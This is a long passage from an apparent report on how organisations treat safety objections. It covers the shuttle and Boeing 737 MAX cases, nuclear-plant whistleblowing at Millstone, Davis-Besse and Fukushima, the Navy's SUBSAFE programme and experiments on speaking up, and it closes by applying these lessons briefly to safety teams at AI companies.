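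Ham said that she had never received a formal request for pictures and that her team had not discussed the issue at its meetings, according to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board partly supports this account. Rocha's team had sent its request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so shuttle managers saw it as a wish rather than an urgent need. The engineers thought the refusal was a final answer to their own request, although it was partly a response to the first request. But the board also found that managers had focused on finding out who wanted the pictures and had not considered whether the pictures would be useful.

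The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003) reports that Rocha was astonished by the refusal and drafted an e-mail about it to colleagues, but never sent it. Members of the damage team told investigators that they had expected peers and managers to ridicule them if they pressed the point.

Unlike Thiokol's managers, who had rejected a correct finding, Columbia's managers received a mistaken one. The damage team used a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. It predicted a gouge deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the engineers argued that the model usually exaggerated damage, and they reported no threat to the flight. They still wanted photographs to check this. Managers replied that they would need to show a "mandatory" requirement, which meant proving that the shuttle was in danger without the photographs that could prove it. The board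 found that the burden of proof had been reversed in the same way on the night before Challenger's launch.

This time safety staff attended the meetings but were mostly silent. When colleagues asked NASA's highest-ranking safety official about the pictures, he deferred to the shuttle's managers. The board traced this weakness partly to funding, because the shuttle programme bought safety services from the offices that were supposed to check it and so could decide how much checking it received. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief worked for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and ran a pre-launch safety review that covered the chief's own work.

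Pictures of the damage might have saved Columbia's crew. At the board's request, NASA worked out what it could have done if a spacewalk on day five had revealed the hole. By working around the clock, it could have launched the shuttle Atlantis by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of canisters to clean their air. The plan needed nearly everything to go right and would have exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam.

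### NASA's technical authority

The board recommended moving some decisions from the shuttle programme to an independent technical authority. According to Warwick of FlightGlobal, the board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The authority's engineers would work outside the programme. They would be responsible for the programme's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only they could grant exceptions to those requirements. Headquarters would fund them, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

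A technical authority puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to go ahead. Managers who want an exception have to request it and justify it, whereas under a stronger safety office, staff who see a danger would still have to object and win the argument.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board based its case for independent safety checking on organisations that already used it, including the US Navy's submarine programme and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks launches for the Air Force. Launches that the corporation had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and customers, so independent checking may not explain the whole gap.

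NASA promised to carry out every recommendation. A status report on SpaceRef later criticised it for doing so before working out whether the same money would have reduced more risk elsewhere. In 2003 NASA opened the Engineering and Safety Center, which was still running its own tests on high-risk projects in 2025, according to NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update*. NASA set up the technical authority under the chief engineer in 2005, and within about two years had reorganised it into separate lines for engineering, safety and health. Engineers in these lines work alongside the projects but can take a disagreement up their own chain as far as NASA's administrator.

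In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off the tank again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objection on record but did not press it further, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, they could argue with the person who made the decision, but their independence did not give them a veto.

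A more recent case, the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, went worse. Several thrusters failed on the way to the space station in June 2024, and NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation and put the flight in its most serious class of mishap because, although nobody was hurt, there had been potential for a significant accident (NASA, 2026). Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* lists three root causes. NASA had left so much to Boeing that it didn't know the spacecraft well enough to certify it, Boeing's design let parts operate outside their tested limits, and NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced its view of the risk. Boeing said the report would reinforce its work on the capsule (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

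NASA's outside safety panel criticised the handling of the Starliner flight as well as the hardware. In *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, one member says it was unclear for too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions, because nobody declared a mishap or close call at the time. A declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. In its 2025 report, as summarised by NASA, the panel lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges and asks for prompt declarations in future. SpaceQ adds that budget cuts will shrink NASA's staff to its smallest since 1960, while companies provide more of its spacecraft as a service. Engineers may lose the knowledge they need to judge exceptions well, even if they keep the formal right to refuse them.

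### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and had let it rely on a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has long delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees because it doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. It used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported to it. By the time the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing chose and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

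In November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the regulator. 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing could not tell from the survey how often pressure changed a technical decision, but it had warning, well before the crashes, that many of these employees did not feel free to act for the regulator.

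In its final report in September 2020, the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. For example, it cited a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session but did not tell the agency. The committee's senior Republicans replied that the certification system should be improved, not dismantled, and Boeing said that it had learned hard lessons and changed its practices.

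Congress then ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture, which the FAA published in February 2024. The reviewers found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Staff were confused about which of Boeing's several reporting channels to use and doubted that the channels would protect them. Boeing had by then moved the employees who acted for the FAA out of the ordinary chain of command. The reviewers thought this reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, because managers could still affect these employees' pay and layoff ranking.

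The concern was still current in September 2025, when the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations in 2023 and early 2024. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these representatives to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, even though the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Later that month, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its own new aircraft.

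### Warnings that came to nothing

Shuttle managers had to deal with far more warnings than the few that the inquiries followed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found 5,396 hazards on NASA's list of critical shuttle items. NASA classed 4,222 of them as able to destroy the shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of those. Nobody could therefore have identified which serious hazard was about to cause an accident just from knowing that managers had accepted it.

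At least eight shuttle flights returned safely with O-ring trouble in the type of joint that later failed on Challenger. A safe return does not show that a warning was wrong. If a fault destroys one launch in ten, an engineer who objects to every launch is right about the risk each time, even though nine in ten succeed. To judge that engineer fairly, an investigator has to ask what the evidence supported before the launch and ignore how the flight ended.

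The Columbia board made some effort to do this. It described the foam strikes as engineers had seen them at the time, one by one and with trouble-free flights in between. It also noted that NASA had grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts that were obviously dangerous. The board mentioned these cases, in which warnings worked, only briefly. A detailed study of them might explain more about influence than another account of a failure.

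In hindsight, people can also link a warning to an accident that had a different cause. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged Boeing to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing carried on, and the first crash of a 737 MAX happened four months later. Official investigators attributed the MAX crashes mainly to MCAS and the way Boeing had designed and certified it, although Pierson has argued that they paid too little attention to the factory.

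Even a careful inquiry depends on its investigators' ideas about what causes accidents. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the search for a "root cause" tends to find technical faults and operators' mistakes but miss the conditions around them. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, argues that later writers on Challenger mostly reused the Rogers Commission's evidence to confirm its view that Marshall had communicated badly. Marshall has an interest in saying so, but the point about reused evidence is fair. The two shuttle inquiries are also not independent. According to NASA (2006), the Columbia board gave organisational causes equal weight with technical ones partly because Vaughan urged it to, and her idea of normalisation of deviance came from studying Challenger. The board's use of that idea is therefore weak evidence for it.

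Attributing an accident to the organisation can also leave nobody accountable for the decisions behind it. According to CBS News, the Columbia board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told senators that no single person was responsible, and Senator John McCain called this infuriating and replied that machines had not made the decisions.

### Training crews to speak up

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing gear problem. The other two men in the cockpit knew fuel was low and had mentioned it, but neither insisted that he act on it. Ten people died. Investigators recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews and teach other crew members to be assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began this training in 1981.

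Crew resource management training is compulsory at American airlines. Captains practise asking for others' views before giving their own. Junior crew members practise stating a concern, proposing a response, and repeating the concern more firmly if the captain doesn't respond. Airlines usually rehearse this in simulators, so that first officers have contradicted a captain several times before they have to do it in an emergency.

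In 2001 the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training. Crews generally liked the training, and it tended to improve their attitudes and their behaviour in simulators. The reviewers could not establish that it had reduced accidents, because crashes are too rare for an easy comparison and aircraft and air traffic control were improving over the same years. A cockpit is also an unusually favourable place to challenge a superior, because the captain would die in the same crash as the first officer. Thiokol's managers, who were in Utah when Challenger took off, did not share the astronauts' risk.

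### Confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 to spread safety warnings, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 it gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. The FAA still pays most of the cost of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA receives and analyses the reports.

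A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a form describing what happened. The form includes a strip with their name and contact details, which NASA's analysts may use to phone them with questions. The analysts then return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keep no copy. They remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Reports of accidents and crimes do not get this protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities.

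The protection from punishment is limited. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, but it can still act if it learns about the violation in another way. In that case, it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person reported within ten days, broke the rule by accident and has no violation on record from the previous five years, though the finding that they broke a rule can still go on their record. Reporting does not protect someone who deliberately ignored a safety rule.

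NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Most reports describe events in which nobody was hurt, so they include many warnings that never reach an accident inquiry. But people choose whether to report, and some do so mainly for the protection it gives them. A rise in reports about one airport may mean that the airport has become more dangerous or that pilots there have become more willing to report. NASA cautions database users not to treat the counts as accident rates.

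## Failures and reforms in nuclear power and submarines

Workers at an American nuclear plant can take a safety concern to a manager, to the plant's employee concerns programme or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants. In the early 1990s the Millstone plant in Connecticut had all three routes, but none worked well. The NRC eventually required Millstone to treat objectors better as a condition of running its reactors.

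### Millstone

In March 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at Millstone, was ordering a part for the cooling system of the pool that holds used fuel. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, he looked up how much heat the pool had to handle and found that nobody had done the calculation for the way the plant refuelled. Staff were moving the whole reactor core into the pool at once, which added nearly three times the heat that the safety analysis covered. A consultant agreed that this was an unanalysed safety question and later warned that the pool could slowly boil if its main cooling failed. One manager told Time that these calculations were too conservative and that the two sides had a legitimate difference of professional opinion.

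Galatis wrote to the chief executive and later petitioned the NRC to refuse a licence amendment that would allow the practice. The NRC replied that the petition fell outside the relevant rules, and granted the amendment two weeks later. Its inspector general then found that Millstone had been refuelling improperly for 20 years, and that NRC inspectors had known about the practice without realising it was a violation. A later NRC survey found that most American plants unloaded the whole core, which can make refuelling safer, but that 15 of them might have broken licence commitments by doing so.

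Time also reported that employees at Northeast Utilities, which owned Millstone, could lose part of their bonus for raising safety issues that cost money. The company replied that it had a second set of bonuses for people who raised such issues. Galatis never got one. In a 1996 internal document, the company reported that 38% of employees did not trust their managers enough to raise concerns willingly.

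In a summary published by the NRC (1996), a review group found that the vast majority of complaints at Millstone had little safety significance, though many involved potentially important problems with procedures or quality checks and a few affected safety. A manager who dismissed every complaint would usually have been right but would have missed the few that affected safety. The group was more critical of how long the problems had lasted. Managers had already heard about every one of them, often from the company's own reviews, which went back to 1991. The group also criticised an attitude within the NRC that allegations were a burden and a distraction from more important work.

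By then all three reactors were shut, two of them because of doubts about safety equipment. In October 1996 the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) barred Northeast from restarting any of them until it had a plan to resolve employees' concerns and protect the people who raised them. The company also had to hire an outside overseer, approved by the NRC, whose members had never been involved in the work they would oversee. The overseer reported to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften its findings before the NRC saw them.

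Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, sets out what Millstone had to show before it could restart. Employees had to be willing to raise concerns, and managers had to resolve them in a sensible order. The concerns programme had to deal with any that managers failed to resolve. Managers also had to find and fix the departments where people were afraid to speak up. The overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, graded the plant against 12 signs of a strong safety culture. It interviewed workers from every department, 239 in mid-1997 and 298 in February 1998.

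Even under this scrutiny, the company took action against two contractors in the summer of 1997 and then reversed it as inappropriate. It then set up a board of senior managers to review serious disciplinary measures before they took effect. Advance review matters because a dismissal can frighten colleagues immediately, even if an appeal overturns it a year later.

Employees took 96 concerns to the company in 1996 and 199 in 1997. Allegations made directly to the NRC rose only from 71 to 74, though 74 was the highest number for any American plant in 1997. The NRC's staff concluded that workers had become more willing to trust the company. That is plausible, but these counts are as ambiguous as counts of confidential reports in aviation. NEAC, a state advisory council, called the matter a subjective judgement in 1997 and noted that some employees still felt uncomfortable reporting concerns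 to managers.

The NRC allowed the first reactor to restart in the summer of 1998. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, recommended ending the oversight because the improvements had lasted seven months with little involvement from Little Harbor, and the NRC ended it in March 1999. Northeast had a powerful reason to cooperate, since repair costs and lost revenue had nearly bankrupted it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). It had also expanded the staff of its concerns programme from three or four people to about 25. Millstone is good evidence that managers can change how they treat objectors when a regulator keeps their plant shut until they do, but poor evidence that a concerns programme would do the same without that pressure.

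### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had a steel lid, called the head, more than six inches thick. Control rods passed through it in 69 tubes. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which can eat through ordinary steel if it leaks.

Engineers could inspect the head only by pushing a camera through small openings around its edge. *United States v. Siemaszko* (Gibbons, 2010), an appeal court opinion, recounts what they saw. In 1996 an engineer named Prasoon Goyal found boric acid deposits and estimated that he could see 50 or 60% of the head. He suggested adding access doors, but the plant never did. In 1998 an inspector found fist-sized lumps. By 2000, red-brown acid was streaming out of the openings.

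There were clues elsewhere in the building. *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), a presentation by the plant's operator, FENOC, shows that staff once changed a radiation monitor's filters every month but eventually had to change them every day or two. The filters contained rust. In August 1999 staff installed four extra air filters to remove the rust, but engineers did not consider the reactor head as a possible source.

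In 2000 Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of the cooling system, placed a hold on the reactor vessel head that required action before the reactor restarted. A supervisor, David Geisen, removed the hold, saying that staff would clean off all the deposits before the restart. They cleaned only part of the head, and the reactor restarted. Siemaszko had a form of stop authority, but a superior could override it.

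The following year, engineers at a similar plant found dangerous cracks around the control rod tubes. The NRC asked high-risk plants to inspect theirs by 31 December 2001 or explain why they could safely wait. FENOC wanted to wait for its scheduled refuelling in the spring, because an early shutdown would be expensive. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. Soon after the shutdown, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the steel. Only a thin lining remained at that spot. It was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

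FENOC had won the extra weeks partly by overstating how well its staff had inspected the head. Goyal questioned the claims in drafts of the first letter to the NRC and refused to approve it until colleagues gave assurances that there was no problem. The Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) reports that the company admitted prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. A jury later convicted Siemaszko on three counts, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. In *How We Almost Blew Ohio* (2008), Siemaszko's defenders told Mother Jones that the engineer had deceived nobody and had repeatedly asked for a thorough cleaning. The requests and the hold are compatible with the conviction, because someone who objects to a danger may later help to play it down.

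In its own analysis, FENOC blamed managers who, from the mid-1990s, had focused on production and done the minimum that regulators required. Staff had come to assume that a problem wasn't serious unless someone proved it was. Investigators found the same reversed burden of proof in both shuttle accidents. Bonuses for senior managers rewarded production more than safety. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC responded that the company had been in "complete denial" about the possibility of cracks.

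The regulator was also somewhat critical of itself. According to the NRC (2002) summary of its lessons, a task force found that the damage had been preventable. An NRC inspector had learned about the deposits in 2000 but had not told a supervisor, and regional managers had been busy with plants that seemed to be in worse shape.

The Commission was much less willing to accept criticism of the delay. Its inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FENOC money, and that NRC staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) replied for the Commission that its experts had unanimously considered the short delay safe. The cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted, and nobody who made the decision at the NRC had known about the corrosion. Meserve conceded only that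 staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and understood FENOC's interim precautions better.

Meserve's point about hindsight is fair, but GAO's criticism does not depend on hindsight. The NRC's own risk estimate, made before anyone found the hole, already exceeded the level the agency generally accepted, and GAO's advisers thought the estimate too low. Because the NRC gave no written rationale for more than a year, GAO could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable.

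### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out most of its power. Three reactors melted down. The main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and the water reached about 15 metres.

Staff at the operator, TEPCO, had seen a similar figure three years earlier. In 2002 a government earthquake panel had warned that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 a subsidiary modelled such an earthquake at TEPCO's request and found that the tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences were designed for 5.7 metres.

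The Japanese government's investigation committee described TEPCO's response in its interim report of December 2011. Engineers presented the estimate to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. At a second meeting in July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method behind the estimate, and TEPCO built no new defences in the meantime. Muto and another senior manager regarded the wave as hypothetical. One of the engineers later testified in court that the decision was so unexpected that the strength went out of him. TEPCO gave the nuclear regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

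In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. TEPCO at first said it could not have foreseen such a wave. It later accepted that it could have prepared better, and that its staff had feared that admitting the plant needed stronger protection would alarm the public and add to pressure to shut it down.

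Japanese courts have been more sympathetic to the managers. A court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, and in March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court made the acquittals of the two still alive final. Three months later, the Tokyo High Court overturned a judgment that had ordered former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen. Judges doubted that the 2002 warning was reliable enough to have required managers to shut the plant. Requiring a shutdown takes stronger evidence than requiring managers to make backup generators watertight while they waited for the study. Commissioning more research can be a reasonable response to an uncertain warning, but at Fukushima it had the same effect as rejecting the warning.

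### Formal dissent at the NRC

NRC employees who disagree with their own agency have two formal procedures, which apply at different times.

Non-concurrence applies to documents still in draft, such as safety evaluations. An employee who helped write the document, or whose approval it needs, can refuse to concur, giving the reasons in writing. The employee's supervisor comments, the people responsible for the document reply to each point, and the official who will sign it decides whether to change it. The objection stays on the record even if the official overrules it, and the employee can ask for it to be made public.

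A differing professional opinion challenges a decision the NRC has already made. The employee submits a written case, and a senior manager appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the decision. The employee can suggest one of its members. The panel and the employee agree on exactly what is in dispute. The panel then investigates and reports to the head of the relevant office, who decides. The employee can appeal that decision, usually to the NRC's most senior staff official.

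In some published cases, the dissenter clearly lost. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the senior NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that important equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults. A panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected Peck's appeal in 2014. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had partial success with a dispute about cracked tubes in steam generators. Hopenfeld first raised the issue in 1991. Ten years later, a panel of the agency's outside advisers reported that it thought the existing rules protected the public adequately, but agreed that several of Hopenfeld's points needed more research.

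Both procedures force the agency to answer in writing, but neither lets an employee stop a decision. GAO could not find a written answer for the Davis-Besse delay. If Meserve is right that the experts were unanimous, though, nobody would have used either procedure in that case.

### Legal protection for nuclear workers

Congress first protected nuclear whistleblowers in 1978 and strengthened the law in 1992. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The worker must show that raising a safety concern contributed to the punishment. The employer then loses unless it can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The department can order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages. If the department takes more than a year to reach a final decision, the worker may sue in federal court.

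The NRC enforces a separate rule against retaliation. It can fine the company, but it can't give anyone their job back.

Both routes can be slow. The NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) announced that the NRC had appointed a judge to re-examine dismissals from 1996, after its inspector general questioned how the agency had handled them. According to the NRC, the review team found insufficient evidence of retaliation in those dismissals but found that Northeast had discriminated against three other employees in 1993 and 1995. Those three waited at least three years for that finding. Galatis had left in 1996 with a severance agreement, and Christianity Today later reported that he still missed the job.

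### Peer review by competitors

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant. The team watches people work, interviews them and compares what it finds with the industry's best practices. INPO then gives the plant a grade and discusses it with the company's chief executive.

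Companies accept this partly because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public or the government against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book on INPO. They also have a financial reason, since the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Sharing was easier than in most industries because for many years electricity companies had local monopolies and rarely competed for customers.

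INPO can also take its concerns past a chief executive to the company's board. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after it learned that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO judged the owner's recovery plans inadequate and told the company's board, and the company's top two executives soon left.

INPO keeps the details of its reviews confidential. Plant staff may speak more freely as a result, but outsiders can't check how often the reviewers miss problems, as they missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

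### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine Thresher sank in the Atlantic on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, after which the reactor shut down and the crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to surface. During the submarine's last overhaul, workers had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the testing did not delay the ship. About 14% were below standard, and if the untested joints were similar, Thresher went to sea with some 400 substandard joints.

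The Navy created the SUBSAFE programme that year. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out or help the crew recover from flooding, and it divides power over them among three groups. Programme managers control the budget and schedule. A separate technical authority, on which NASA modelled its own, sets the requirements and decides which exceptions are acceptable, so a manager who wants a cheaper repair can choose only among options it has approved. A safety and quality office checks that everyone has followed the rules.

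Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. An engineer's confidence in a weld is not evidence, and even a good weld does not meet the requirement without a record. Auditors compare these records with the submarine before it first goes to sea. Other audits examine the shipyards and offices that do the work, and the audit teams often include people from rival yards.

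The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one at sea, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and had not received full SUBSAFE certification.

This record is impressive, but the comparison makes the programme look more effective than it should, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. From the end of the Second World War to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines: one after a battery explosion, one in a collision, and Thresher. Only Thresher clearly suffered the kind of failure that SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, about three would be expected in the next 60, and if they happened at random, the chance of having none would be roughly 4%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a rate based on a single accident is very uncertain. The effect of SUBSAFE also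 can't be separated in this record from the effects of better steel, design and training, which arrived in the same decades, or of the later fall in the number of submarines at sea.

The record also does not prove that the evidence behind each certificate was sound. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud over steel castings for the Navy's submarines. Thomas had falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. No submarine is known to have failed because of the fraud, but audits did not expose it in some 30 years. It was noticed by a colleague who was preparing to take over Thomas's job and saw that records had been altered.

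## Experiments on speaking up, near misses and reporting

On the night before Challenger's launch, two engineers stopped arguing against it when they saw that they weren't persuading their managers. Experiments can test how much it matters whether managers ask for objections, although an inquiry can't establish whether these two engineers would have continued if asked.

### Inviting objections

Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, then had each one assist a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon followed an encouraging script with 28 randomly chosen students, which included the line "Your opinion is important." The surgeon told the other 27 to follow instructions and save their questions for next time. Later in the operation, the surgeon told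 every student to cut without burning. Of the encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 (30%) of the discouraged ones.

The difference is 52 percentage points, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 75. The experiment had no neutral surgeon, so it can't separate the benefit of encouragement from the harm of discouragement. The students also knew the instruction was wrong because they had just learned the correct procedure, while safety staff are rarely so certain.

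Training subordinates to speak up has had less consistent results. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015), in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*, randomly assigned practising anaesthesiologists in Boston to a workshop on speaking up, and the workshop made no difference to their behaviour in later simulations. A course for 110 newly qualified doctors in Ireland improved their knowledge but not their behaviour. But the review *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* cites two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training. None of these studies compared training juniors with changing how their seniors behave. Crew resource management in aviation does both, so its record can't show which matters more.

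A newer study, *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, examined short briefings held by surgical teams during real operations. After the briefings began, technicians, anaesthesia staff and circulating nurses rated it easier to speak up, but surgical residents' ratings did not change. Ratings were already high in all groups, averaging around 6 out of 7, and the study compared the periods before and after the change without random assignment. The result is encouraging, but the ratings measure how easy speaking up felt, not whether staff did it more often.

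### The effect of one ally

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked male students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Students made mistakes less than 1% of the time when alone, but gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time when facing the unanimous group. When Asch added one partner who answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of that level.

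In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth explains that even a mistaken ally makes it easier for others to disagree, because a majority's power comes from its unanimity. Asch also found that errors rose when the partner left the room, but rose more when the partner stayed and joined the majority. If the same holds in a company, a critic who resigns may do less damage to colleagues' independence than one who gives in.

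Asch's basic result has held up. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with Swiss students in 2023 and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. But Asch's subjects only had to state what they could see. An ally can help someone voice a doubt, but the manager may still not act on it. Thiokol's engineers had allies on the call when their managers overruled them.

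### Sincere and appointed dissenters

Some organisations try to create an ally by appointing a devil's advocate, someone who must argue against the favoured plan. Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that supposedly came from three others, but that the experimenters had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award out of conviction, or made the same arguments for a high award after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

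Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view, while sincere dissent led to more varied thinking. Since the arguments were identical, the difference came from knowing that the dissenter was playing a role. In a follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and graded the solutions people produced. Sincere dissent again did better, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate privately held the assigned position.

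In a German experiment, 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three, looking for information before making a decision. Groups whose members really disagreed searched in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's advocate.

Appointed dissent may still be better than some alternatives. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions than groups that debated two opposing plans, but took longer to do so. Both methods use assigned roles, so this doesn't contradict Nemeth's result.

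An AI company would therefore probably achieve little by asking a different employee to oppose each launch. The implications for a safety team are less clear, because its members are paid to look for problems but usually believe what they report and have their own test results to support it. Colleagues may still discount an objection as "what safety always says". The team can reduce that risk by choosing its own objections and openly approving releases it considers safe, so that colleagues can tell when it is worried.

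### Near misses

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) uses "near miss" to mean a good outcome that depended on chance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to read about a space project that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck, and to rate its manager. Participants, including those working at NASA, mistakenly gave the lucky manager about the same rating as the successful one. Both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's.

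In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability, so someone can give the right number and still take the risk more lightly than before. They also considered whether people had sensibly lowered their estimates, since surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small. For example, suppose engineers think that a fault destroys either 10% or 40% of launches, and consider both equally likely. Their average estimate is 25%, and after one safe launch it should fall, but only to 22%.

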